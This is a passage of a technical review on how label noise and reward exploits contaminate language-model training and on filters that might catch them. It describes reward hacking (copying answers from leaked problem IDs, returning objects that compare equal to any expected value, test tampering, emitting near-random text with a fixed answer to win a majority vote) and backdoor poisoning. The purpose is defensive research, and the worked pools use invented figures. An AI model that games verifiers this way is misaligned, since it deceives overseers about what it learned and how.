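Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which feature a network will use from the number of bits it would take to describe the training labels. Leaving out a constant, the cost of using rule *p* on *N* examples is

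$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where *L* is the length of the rule in bits and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example caused by the rule's imperfect predictions. Suppose a shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and costs 0.5 extra bits per example, while the intended rule takes 10,000 bits and costs 0.05. The shortcut is cheaper up to 20,000 examples, and beyond that the intended rule is.

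The opposite happens when an unwanted cue is more complex than the intended rule but more accurate on the training data. A small dataset then keeps the model from learning the cue, because the gain in accuracy doesn't yet outweigh the added complexity. Marty and colleagues tested both cases with digit images that carried a simple colour cue and a set of watermarks that a network would have to memorize. They report that the networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts.

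More data helps against an ordinary shortcut because the shortcut gets some training examples wrong. An outcome filter removes these failures from the training data, since the verifier rejects any trace where copying from the problem ID produces a wrong answer. The exploit traces that pass become training targets, so the rule that best fits the data reproduces them as often as they occur. Collecting more traces from the same pipeline therefore does not train the model to drop the exploit.

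### Early learning with wrong reference answers

Yang and colleagues ran the closest test of early learning in reasoning models, training Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning with some wrong reference answers. They measured how often the model's most common answer across its attempts at a problem was actually correct, and compared problems with right and wrong references. With half of the references wrong, this accuracy at first rose at a similar rate in both groups, to over 60%. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong references fell behind. Yang and colleagues call the early phase *early correctness coherence*.

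Their explanation is that learning to solve one problem helps with others. They prove that right answers gain ground, even on problems with wrong references, if the share of wrong references is below

$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

where *G*<sub>c</sub> and *G*<sub>n</sub> are the average sizes of the advantages on problems with right and wrong references, and γ measures how much reinforcing the right answer to one problem raises the probability of the right answer to another. If the advantages are equal and γ is 0.5, the threshold is one third. Above it, the wrong answers take over. The theorem also assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong reference.

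Online Label Refinement replaces a reference answer with the model's majority answer if the share of attempts giving that answer is rising and it has been the majority answer most often so far. The method starts after a few passes through the data, to give the early phase of learning time to take effect. In a run with half of the reference answers wrong, more than 90% of the majority answers it selected were correct.

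At a noise rate of 50%, the method raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.5% to 41.9% when the model could produce the wrong references itself, and by 8.8 points when it couldn't. Across noise rates from 10% to 90%, the gains averaged just under 4 points in mathematics and 3.3 to 4.6 points on other subjects. At 90% noise with wrong references the model could produce, the method reached 25.1%, barely above the untrained model's 24.8%.

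All of this noise consists of wrong reference answers, not exploits. The method has nothing to refine when an exploit reaches the right answer, and it could even confirm mistakes if a model learns to copy from a leaked answer key that contains errors. The copied errors would become the model's majority answers, grow in share, and stay the same from one pass to the next, so they would meet both conditions.

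The theorem also leaves out how exploits spread. It includes the benefit that right answers on one problem bring to another, but treats each wrong reference as a separate error. Copying from an answer key on one problem makes copying more likely on the rest, so an exploit can spread the way a skill does.

### How quickly the reward levels off

How soon a model's reward stops rising is another sign of what it is learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* defines the *saturation* step as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. Trained on only eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B saturated after 55 steps and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302. By then, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 10.8 points for Llama and 29.7 for Qwen. Further training added at most 1.5 points for Qwen.

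The Llama model fitted its training problems quickly but learned little that carried over to new ones. A language model judge found that Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did. Llama's outputs were also more varied, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain its failure. Models that saturated quickly on clean data also tolerated wrong references less well.

Here the model that memorized more finished first, whereas in Arpit and colleagues' experiments memorization came last. The small dataset probably explains much of the difference, because eight answers take little time to memorize. The models also differ in what they knew before reinforcement learning. To test whether this matters, the study trained a Llama base model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematics and then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full reasoning traces. During reinforcement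 learning, its reward then rose for longer and it improved on new problems, even when 70% of the reference answers were wrong. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions worked much less well.

This is good evidence that prior training affects how a model responds to weak supervision, but the remedy depends on an outcome filter, which kept only reasoning traces with correct final answers. If many of those traces had contained exploits, the fine-tuning might have taught the habits it was supposed to prevent.

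A sudden rise in reward is a useful warning of an exploit, since an exploit that works on every problem can raise the reward on all of them at once. A slow rise is weaker evidence of genuine learning, because the study didn't plant any exploits and a model may find one only after hundreds of steps.

### When to stop training

The simplest use of early learning is *early stopping*, which ends training when accuracy on separate validation problems peaks. Whether this works against an exploit depends on when the model learns the exploit.

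If the exploit is easier to learn than the task, there may be no good time to stop training. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, within about the first tenth of training, models learned to exploit the verifier that tolerated small errors. In self-training, the language model wrote the exploit traces in its own training set, so it could already produce them before fine-tuning began, whereas an image classifier starts without knowing any of the labels. Stopping early can limit how much more often the model uses the exploit, but it also limits what the model learns from genuine traces.

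Early stopping works better against an exploit that takes longer to learn than the task. In Plesner and colleagues' run with a small language model as judge, stopping when the true score peaked would have saved about 5 points, but the weak judge would still have left the model far behind one trained with real tests. A team watching only the judge's scores would have missed the peak, since those scores kept rising.

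Stopping training loses the least when the exploit appears after genuine progress has levelled off. In Lv and colleagues' run with rewards for certain phrases, training past the peak in accuracy only did harm. But average accuracy can level off while the model is still slowly learning to solve hard problems. Stopping then prevents that learning as well as the exploits.

In every case, the team needs validation problems on which the exploit doesn't work. If the exploit relies on a leaked answer, the team can make these by deleting the leak. A model that has learned to read problem IDs will then score higher on the original problems than on the edited copies, and the training step at which the two scores diverge shows when the exploit began to spread.

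## Selecting traces with small loss

*Small-loss selection* removes individual examples from training, whereas early stopping ends training on all of them at once. Both methods rely on networks learning shared patterns before exceptions. When a network has learned the patterns but not yet the exceptions, wrongly labelled examples tend to have a higher loss than correctly labelled ones, so a team can leave out the examples with the highest loss and keep training on the rest. This requires an estimate of how many labels are wrong, but no clean validation problems.

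### The procedure

1. Train the network briefly on all the data.
2. Compute the current loss of every example in the next batch.
3. Keep the fraction 1 − *r* with the smallest losses, where *r* is the estimated share of wrong labels.
4. Update the network on those examples only, and go back to step 2.

The ranking is new each time, so an example that the network skips in one pass can return in the next. Many versions also raise the drop rate gradually. Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs Using Per-Object Co-Teaching*, trained object detectors on labels from a vision-language model and used this drop rate in pass *e* through the data:

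$$r_e = \hat r \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{e}{T_k}\right)$$

With an estimated noise rate *r̂* of 20% and a ramp *T*<sub>k</sub> of ten passes, the network drops 2% of the examples in the first pass, 10% in the fifth and 20% from the tenth onward. In *Beyond the Golden Teacher*, Peng, Gu and colleagues (2026) instead kept more examples as their models improved. They trained a language model and a graph network on labels that the two models had guessed, so they started with only the few most confident guesses.

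Earlier versions differ mainly in how they choose what to drop. MentorNet (2018) trained a separate model to down-weight or discard suspicious examples. DivideMix (2020) fitted two overlapping bell curves to the losses and treated the examples under the curve with the lower average loss as correctly labelled. This avoids guessing the noise rate, but it still assumes the low-loss examples are the clean ones.

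### When a small loss means a right label

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) proved a condition under which that assumption holds in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*. They assume class-conditional noise and a network that predicts the noisy labels as well as possible without memorizing individual ones. Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of dogs as wolves and 20% of wolves as dogs. Such a network gives the label "dog" a probability of 0.8 for a photo of a dog and 0.2 for a photo of a wolf. If both photos are labeled "dog", the loss is 0.22 for the dog and 1.61 for the wolf, so the rule drops the wolf photo.

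In terms of the transition matrix, the condition for every class *i* is

$$T_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\,\max(T_{ij},\, T_{ji})$$

Selecting examples by small loss requires each class to receive its own label more often than it receives any single wrong one, and more often than any other class receives that label. With two labels, most labels in each class must therefore be right, but with ten, the right labels can be a minority. When Gui and colleagues replaced 70% of the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones, only about 37% of all labels were still correct, but 88% of the examples their method selected had the right label. When half or more of a class's labels were changed to that of one other class, some mislabeled examples had smaller losses than correctly labeled ones.

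In the example with dogs and wolves, the ranking holds for a real network if each predicted probability differs from the ideal network's by less than 0.3. Gui and colleagues also recommend averaging each example's loss over all of training, because the loss in a single pass fluctuates. They recommend ranking examples only against others with the same recorded label, because some classes are harder than others. In a test where up to 40% of the labels in some classes had switched to a similar-looking class, 92% of the selected examples were correctly labeled with averaging alone and 95% with both changes.

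The verifier in the invented pool easily meets the condition, since it accepts every trace that should pass and only 7.7% of those that should fail. If its errors were class-conditional, an ideal classifier predicting its verdicts would have a loss of 2.56 on an accepted exploit and zero on a genuine trace. But exploits pass every time, so a classifier that recognized them would have zero loss on both kinds of trace. Gui and colleagues left example-dependent noise for future work.

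Self-training is even further from the theory, because the model's loss is on the text of the trace and not on the verdict.

### What loss measures on a model's own text

A photograph's label comes from outside the network, so a high loss means that the network and the annotator disagree. A self-generated trace has no outside source. The model wrote it by sampling from the same probabilities that go into the loss. At a temperature of 1, the average loss of a model's traces for a problem is

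$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = H\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how varied the model's traces for that problem are. A trace with a low loss is typical of what the model writes. That is no evidence that it solved the problem as intended. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities somewhat, but the model that computes the loss is still close to the one that wrote the trace.

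The loss does contain a little information about the method. Every trace is an exploit, a genuine success or a failure. If *k* is the kind of trace, then

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x) = -\log p_\theta(k\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y\mid k,x)$$

The term with *p*(*k* | *x*) depends on how rare that kind of trace is, and the other term depends on how predictable its wording is, given its kind. On the hard problems in the invented pool, 15% of all attempts are exploits and 4.25% are genuine successes. If those problems are all alike, rarity adds 1.90 to the loss of an exploit and 3.16 to that of a genuine trace. In a trace of 400 tokens, this difference favours the exploit by 0.003 per token. On easy problems, where genuine successes are far more common, rarity favours the genuine trace by about 0.01 per token. Ordinary differences in wording can easily have a larger effect than rarity, so they will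 usually determine the ranking.

Many exploits probably have predictable wording. Opening a file and copying a number takes much the same words on every problem, while a hard derivation often has several reasonable next steps. But a model can also find an exploit by chance and describe it in unusual terms, so traces with exploits could have either lower or higher loss than legitimate ones.

*Iterative label cleaning for transductive and semi-supervised few-shot learning* (2020) compared the losses of right and wrong labels for 500 images. The losses were clearly different when 20% or 40% of the labels were randomized. They overlapped more when the labels were the model's own predictions, because the model gives even its wrong predictions a fairly high probability. Many correct labels still had a smaller loss than any wrong one, so selecting traces with small loss can still help filter out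 wrong answers, but an exploit trace often has the right answer.

### Sums, averages and single tokens

The loss of a trace is the sum of its token losses, so it grows with length. Suppose an exploit has 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.25, and a genuine solution to a hard problem has 2,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.70. The sums are 50 and 1,400. Selecting the traces with the smallest sums would mostly discard long traces, and the longest genuine solutions often belong to the hardest problems.

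Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect and lowers the ratio to 2.8. *Perplexity*, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, is the exponential of this per-token average, so it gives the same ranking. The two traces have perplexities of 1.28 and 2.01.

Averaging the loss over a trace can also hide an exploit. Suppose a trace has 990 ordinary tokens with an average loss of 0.30, and ten tokens with an average loss of 5 where the model takes the answer from the problem's ID. The average over the whole trace is 0.347, compared with 0.30 without those ten tokens, so the only part that reveals the exploit barely changes the score.

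Peng and colleagues instead score an answer by its least likely token, which would make those ten tokens stand out. But their answers are category names only a few tokens long. In a long derivation, the idea that solves a hard problem may be as unlikely as the copying, and a longer trace has more chances to contain an unlikely token.

A team could also drop only the tokens with high loss and keep the rest of the trace. Bhaskar and colleagues do something similar with images, filtering individual labelled objects because one image can contain both right and wrong labels. In the trace with the leaked answer, this would remove the copying but keep the algebra that leads nowhere. This filtering would also stop working once the model had learned to copy, because the copied tokens would then have small loss.

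### Small-loss selection in the invented pool

Suppose the exploits in the invented pool of accepted traces have stock wording and a loss of 0.25 per token, while genuine traces have a loss of 0.35 on easy problems and 0.70 on hard ones. The team knows the contamination rate is 7.7%, so it uses the rule to drop that share, or 402 of the 5,225 traces.

| Accepted traces (invented figures) | Loss per token | Before | Dropped | Left |
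|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 0.25 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Genuine, easy problems | 0.35 | 4,740 | 317 | 4,423 |
| Genuine, hard problems | 0.70 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| All | | 5,225 | 402 | 4,823 |

The rule removes all 85 genuine solutions to hard problems and none of the exploits. The contamination rate rises from 7.7% to 8.3% overall, and from 78% to 100% on hard problems. Repeating the procedure wouldn't correct this. Training on the selected traces lowers the loss of the exploits further, while the model never trains on the genuine hard traces, so their loss stays high.

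Ranking the traces separately by difficulty, as Gui and colleagues do by class, can be misleading. Suppose the team also knows the contamination rate at each difficulty. On easy problems, it drops 100 genuine traces out of the 4,840. On hard problems, it drops 300 of 385, removing all 85 genuine traces and 215 exploits. Every remaining trace on a hard problem is then an exploit, but a team that looked only at the overall contamination rate would think the filter had worked, because that rate falls by half, to 3.8%.

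Small-loss selection is known to discard hard but correct examples. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) favours examples that the network has seldom selected, because correctly labelled examples with large losses help it generalize. It does so cautiously, since this also favours mislabelled examples. In the invented pool, this approach could bring back some of the genuine hard traces, but it would not remove the exploits.

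### A rare exploit with unusual wording

The rule works well if the exploit is rare and its text is unlike anything else the model writes. Suppose the pool has the same 4,825 genuine traces but only 40 exploits, a contamination rate of 0.8%. In each exploit, the model returns a special object that compares equal to whatever the test expects. Code like this is unusual, so these traces have a loss of 1.20 per token. Dropping the 40 traces with the highest loss removes every exploit and no genuine trace.

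The estimate of the noise rate still matters. If the team dropped 2% of the traces to be safe, it would discard 97 traces, including 57 of the 85 genuine solutions to hard problems. If both kinds of exploit were present, the rule would remove the strange exploits but keep the fluent ones.

The result can also depend on which model computes the loss. If a model learned an exploit during reinforcement learning, an earlier version might assign a high loss to traces that use it, even though the current version doesn't. Scoring with the earlier version could then expose the exploit, but it would also give a high loss to any legitimate method the model had learned since.

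### Fields where the lowest losses mark the bad examples

In research on backdoor attacks, the examples to remove are often the ones with the smallest loss. An attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some training images, usually so that the network learns to assign one chosen label to any image with the trigger. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. The loss always fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and for six attacks the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. This loss fell faster when the attack was more successful.

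They found that simply deleting low-loss images early in training wasn't enough. Some poisoned images still had a high loss, and 50 or 100 survivors were enough for some attacks to succeed. After about 20 passes, many clean images had a low loss too. So for the first 20 of 100 passes, they trained with a modified loss:

$$\ell' = \mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

When an example's loss falls below 0.5, the method reverses the sign of that loss, so training pushes it back up. Clean images stay near the threshold, while poisoned ones, which are easier to learn, drop below it. The method then isolates the 1% of images with the smallest loss. For the rest of training, it raises the loss on those images and lowers it on all the others.

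This reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. It worked even though the isolated 1% was much smaller than the poisoned share, because unlearning the trigger on a few images weakened it on the rest. With 70% of the training images poisoned, two of the four attacks tested still succeeded more than 60% of the time. The method was also weaker when the trigger blended into the background like a natural feature.

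In the invented pool, the 1% of traces with the smallest loss would be 52 exploits, so the same procedure would train the model against them. In the pool with the strange exploit, the 1% with the smallest loss would be genuine solutions to easy problems, which the model would unlearn. The unlearning also makes use of the single target label that triggered images share, whereas exploits that copy different answers have no common target. The speed of learning may be less informative too, because the language model could already write its exploits before fine-tuning.

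Nam and colleagues, whose pair of networks appeared in the previous section, also treat low loss as a warning sign. When they train the network that should avoid the shortcut, they give each example this weight:

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

Here ℓ<sub>B</sub> is the loss of the network that relies on the shortcut and ℓ<sub>D</sub> is the loss of the other network. An example with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 probably fits the shortcut and gets a weight of 0.25, while one with losses of 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.75.

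A cruder version of this idea weights each trace by its own loss. In the invented pool, it would lower the contamination rate by weight from 7.7% to 5.5% overall, and from 78% to 56% on hard problems. In the pool with the strange exploit, it would raise the rate from 0.8% to 2.7%. Nam and colleagues also found that the gap in loss almost vanished when the shortcut was no easier than the task, so favoring traces with either high or low loss may not help.

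### Structured errors in preference learning

The closest test in reinforcement learning used simulated robots. In preference-based learning, a teacher compares two short recordings of a robot's behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict which one the teacher prefers. RIME, a noise-robust method, adapts small-loss selection to this setting. It treats a recorded preference as correct if it is close to the reward model's prediction, and reverses preferences it classifies as wrong.

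*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME with preference errors that depended on the recordings. The table gives the robot's average score over five runs when 30% of the preferences were wrong.

| Which preferences were wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 363 | 473 | 313 |
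| Pairs the reward model found hardest to separate | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs where the wrong preference best matched the reward model's prediction | 550 | 408 | 85 |
| Pairs that differed strongly in joint torque | 625 | 440 | 216 |

Structured errors did more damage than random ones on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but less on Walker. Scores varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even so, RIME was not the top method in 94% of the comparisons on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, although its three competitors had no explicit way of handling noise.

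Wrong preferences that match the reward model's prediction are the most similar to fluent exploits, because their small loss gives the filter no reason to remove them. They were designed to get past RIME, but their success was clear on only some tasks. The torque errors suggest that wrong labels may be easier to recognize when they all share a visible feature. A shared feature such as a file name could also expose an exploit, but a team would have to look for it directly, because averaging the loss over the whole trace can hide it.

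### No direct test so far

No published test seems to compare the loss of exploit traces with that of genuine ones. Small-loss selection isn't among the ten families of remedies for verifier errors in Gupta and Joshi's survey. In their work on gradient fingerprints, Wang and colleagues compute each trace's loss to get its gradient, but the gradient's size alone didn't separate exploits from other traces. The two main detectors they compare against don't use loss.

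The closest measurement is of memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B through 150 steps of training with deliberately incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, much of which the model had probably seen before, the perplexity of the answers fell while that of the full text rose. Both rose for Llama and OLMo models, which showed no sign of having memorized the test. On a newer benchmark without leaked questions, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

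Filtering by the loss on the answer tokens alone would therefore tend to favour memorized answers, while filtering by the loss on the full text might not. But Yan and colleagues measured how well the model predicted reference texts, and didn't compare accepted traces in which the model had used memory with those in which it hadn't.

The data for a direct test now exist. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) released 173,561 coding traces from Qwen3-8B, about 34,000 of which contain an attempted shortcut. It compared detectors based on code features, word frequencies, a prompted language model and the model's internal states, but none based on loss. Anyone with a copy of Qwen3-8B could compute the loss of each accepted trace and count how often an exploit has a lower loss than an honest solution to the same problem. The annotations distinguish tampering with tests from hard-coding outputs,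 so the results could be compared across these kinds of exploit.

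## Co-teaching and agreement between models

A network that trains on the examples it gives the smallest loss tends to reinforce its mistakes, because training on a wrong label lowers the loss on it. *Co-teaching* tries to break this cycle by having two networks choose data for each other. Like panels of language-model judges, it treats agreement from another model as evidence that a label is right. This evidence is weaker when the models make the same mistakes.

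### Two networks that filter for each other

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trained two networks with the same architecture but different random starting parameters. Both networks apply small-loss selection to each batch, and each then trains on the examples that the other selected. The drop rate rises gradually, as in the schedule in the previous section, so the share they keep in pass *T* through the data is

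$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \cdot \min\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\, 1\right)$$

where τ is the estimated noise rate and *T*<sub>k</sub> is 10. If 45% of the labels are wrong, the share falls to 55% by the tenth pass.

The method relies on the two networks making different mistakes. Suppose the first network has begun to memorize a photograph of a wolf labelled "dog" and selects it for the second to train on. The second network probably hasn't memorized the photograph, so its loss on it is still high and it won't pass it back. Han and colleagues compare this to students checking each other's exam papers, but they give no theoretical guarantee for the method.

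The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of corrupted labels.

| Method | 45% switched to one other class | 50% randomized | 20% randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.5% | 48.9% | 76.3% |
| Forward correction, estimated matrix | 6.6% | 59.8% | 84.6% |
| One network, small loss (MentorNet) | 58.1% | 71.1% | 80.8% |
| Co-teaching | 72.6% | 74.0% | 82.3% |

The second network added 14 points when the wrong labels followed a fixed pattern, but only 2 or 3 points when they were random. On CIFAR-100, the gain was only about 3 points even with patterned errors. Accuracy also depended heavily on the drop rate. On handwritten digits with 45% of labels switched, dropping 25% more examples than the noise rate implied raised accuracy from 87.6% to 97.9%, while dropping 50% more lowered it to 69.5%.

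### Training where the networks disagree

Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, found that the two networks become more alike during training. Once they select the same examples, co-teaching works no better than one network choosing for itself. Their variant, Co-teaching+, first has both networks predict the class of every example and drops those on which they agree. Each network then selects small-loss examples from the rest and passes them to the other.

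On a set of small images in 200 classes, adding the disagreement step raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.2% when half of the labels were random. With 45% of labels switched to one other class, it lowered accuracy from 27.4% to 26.5%. Disagreement doesn't work without the small-loss step. An earlier method, Decoupling, trains on all the disagreements. In Han and colleagues' test with patterned errors, it did no better than ordinary training, because wrong labels were as common among the disagreements as in the rest of the data.

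With traces, the choice between agreement and disagreement depends on whether the second model uses the same exploits. Suppose a second model attempts each problem in the invented pool once, and its honest attempts pass as often as the first model's. The team could keep an accepted trace only if the second model also passes that problem, or only if it fails. The contamination rate, originally 7.7%, would become:

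| Second model (invented figures) | Keep if it passes | Keep if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits exactly the same problems | 12.3% | 0% |
| Exploits as often, but on unrelated problems of the same difficulty | 3.9% | 12.7% |
| Never exploits | 2.6% | 14.1% |

Requiring the models to agree on a trace raises the proportion of reward-exploiting traces in the training data if the models share the same exploits. If their exploits differ, requiring disagreement has that effect instead, so a team needs to know whether the models share exploits to choose the right rule.

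Even the low rates of 3.9% and 2.6% are less impressive than they look, because agreement lowers them mainly by removing hard problems, where the second model rarely passes. At most 16 of the 85 genuine solutions to hard problems are kept, and 78% of the remaining traces on those problems are still exploits. If the second model reaches the same answer without an exploit, that shows the problem is solvable, but the first model may still have copied the answer.

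### Mistakes with a common cause

The benefit of a second filter shrinks quickly when its mistakes overlap with those of the first. Suppose each of two peers wrongly keeps a share *p* of the exploits, and the team trains only on traces that both keep. If ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share of exploits that survive is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With *p* = 10%, both peers let through 1% of exploits if their errors are independent and 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Of the 400 exploits in the invented pool, one peer would let through 40, two independent peers 4, and two correlated peers 22. A 10% error rate is also optimistic, because small-loss selection kept all 400 exploits when they had stock wording. A second peer that assigned low loss to the same wording would keep them all too.

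The two models' errors are likely to be highly correlated. Han and colleagues' networks started from different random parameters, whereas two copies of a language model start fine-tuning with the same knowledge and tendencies. The training setup can also lead both models to the same exploit. If both receive the problem ID that contains the answer, and the same verifier rewards both for copying it, training reinforces the exploit in both. Changing the random seed or the order of the data does not remove that shared reward.

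Co-teaching works better on lucky guesses, because two models' guesses can be independent. Suppose two models solve the same 20% of five-option questions by sound reasoning and guess on the rest. Lucky guesses then make up 44% of each model's correct answers. If the models guess independently, keeping only the questions that both get right lowers that share to 14%. But if both guess by picking the option closest in meaning to the question, they will often make the same lucky guess, and requiring agreement will remove fewer of them.

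### How many votes a panel is worth

A common way to express overlap between judges is the number of *effective votes*, meaning how many independent judges would give an equally precise average. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 votes, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.

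*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five of them would have been equivalent to 1.96.

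The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A simulation with the same error rates but independent judges predicted about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, compared with an expected count of less than one for independent judges. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy across the datasets, even with access to the correct labels. People also disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found a similar figure of 2.0 votes on a test of which response is better.

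Newer judges are more accurate, but their errors are no less correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses. Each chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. Choosing judges from different companies didn't reduce the problem. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

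Mixing strong and weak judges did raise the number of effective votes. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one averaged only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the count from 1.88 to 3.83. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% of the three strongest judges alone. The small judges were right only about 66% of the time, and the formula for effective votes ignores accuracy.

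Hossain and colleagues also tested a setup close to the original co-teaching one. Two Qwen judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second of these judges to a panel was equivalent to adding 0.11 votes.

The average correlation between judges can be misleading about exploits. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority became less reliable. Similarly, a panel might seem fairly independent on ordinary mistakes and still accept every trace that uses one exploit. A team would need known exploits in its test set to detect this. Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has yet tested methods for combining correlated judges in reinforcement learning.

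### A model that agrees with itself

Some pipelines have no answer key or second model, so they sample many answers to a problem from one model and treat the most common answer as correct. The samples are drawn independently from the same distribution, so voting removes occasional errors but not a wrong answer that the model gives more often than the right one. If a model gives one particular wrong answer half the time and the right answer 30% of the time, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

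In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this vote as the reward in reinforcement learning. They sampled 32 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and rewarded each answer that matched the majority. Early in training, accuracy on separate competition problems rose about as fast as it did with rewards based on true answers. It peaked at roughly double the starting model's accuracy.

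On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 difficult mathematics problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem was. This gets the full reward on every problem, because identical answers always agree with their majority. The model learned to exploit this loophole in the verifier without any leaked answers.

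*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, including majority voting and measures of confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Careful tuning delayed the fall, but even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps on a large training set.

They explain the pattern with a simplified model of training. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer, and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from a reference model. The best possible result of one update is

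$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With β = 1, a probability of 40% becomes 64% after one such update and 83% after two, though real updates move it only part of that distance. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, so training makes the model more confident in whichever answer it already preferred. When He et al. trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for confidence, its top answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them.

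Models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable over 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. He et al. suggest that a model can fit a few problems individually without changing how it answers others.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set, which could be as little as 1% of the data. The second was to keep using the untrained model's majority answers instead of updating them, which worked about as well and was more stable. The third was to train only on the one-third of problems with the clearest majorities. Like the second method, this needs no true answers. Gupta and Joshi report that true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse in one study, provided the researchers chose those problems carefully instead of at random.

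None of this would filter out an exploit that reaches the right answer. On the hard problems in the invented pool, 15% of attempts are exploits and about 4% are genuine solutions. If the failed attempts are spread over many wrong answers, the right answer wins the vote with 19% of the attempts. The traces that match it are the ones the verifier accepted, and 78% of them are exploits.

### Peers that know different things

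A natural remedy is to choose peer models that differ in more than their random seed. Co-teaching grew out of *co-training*, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in 1998. Co-training requires two separate sets of features, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to it, and gives each classifier one set. Han and colleagues dropped this requirement, which did little harm when label errors were random, but separate feature sets may be the most important part of the method when the errors come from exploits.

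Peng and colleagues come closest to the older idea by pairing a language model with a graph network. The models sort items such as research papers into subjects, starting from a few labelled examples per subject. The language model relies mostly on the text and does poorly when it is short or ambiguous, while the graph network relies on citations and does poorly on papers with few links. The two models exchange their most confident guesses over several rounds. When the language model changes its answer to one that the graph network supports, it is also trained to prefer the new answer to the old one.

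With three labelled examples per subject, Peng and colleagues gained 7.86 percentage points on one citation network and 7.73 on another over an earlier method in which a fixed graph network assessed the language model's predictions. The two models are not fully separate, because the language model's prompt also includes the text of neighbouring papers. The errors were the models' own wrong predictions, and neither model had a leaked answer to copy or a verifier to exploit.

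Other recent methods use peers that differ much less from each other. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried two changes to majority voting. In the first, the model answers a problem and a rephrased version of it, and the majority answer to each serves as the reference for the other. In the second, for which they cite co-teaching as an inspiration, the reference answers come from a slowly changing average of the model's past versions.

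Rephrasing prevented collapse on one training set but not on DAPO, while training with the slow teacher was stable on both. After training on DAPO, Qwen3-8B scored 78.6% on MATH-500 with plain majority voting, 80.6% with the slow teacher, and 86.6% with true answers. Both methods were tested against wrong majority answers and might not do much against an exploit. A rephrased problem can still come with the same leaked file, and the slow teacher would pick up the student's exploit a little later.

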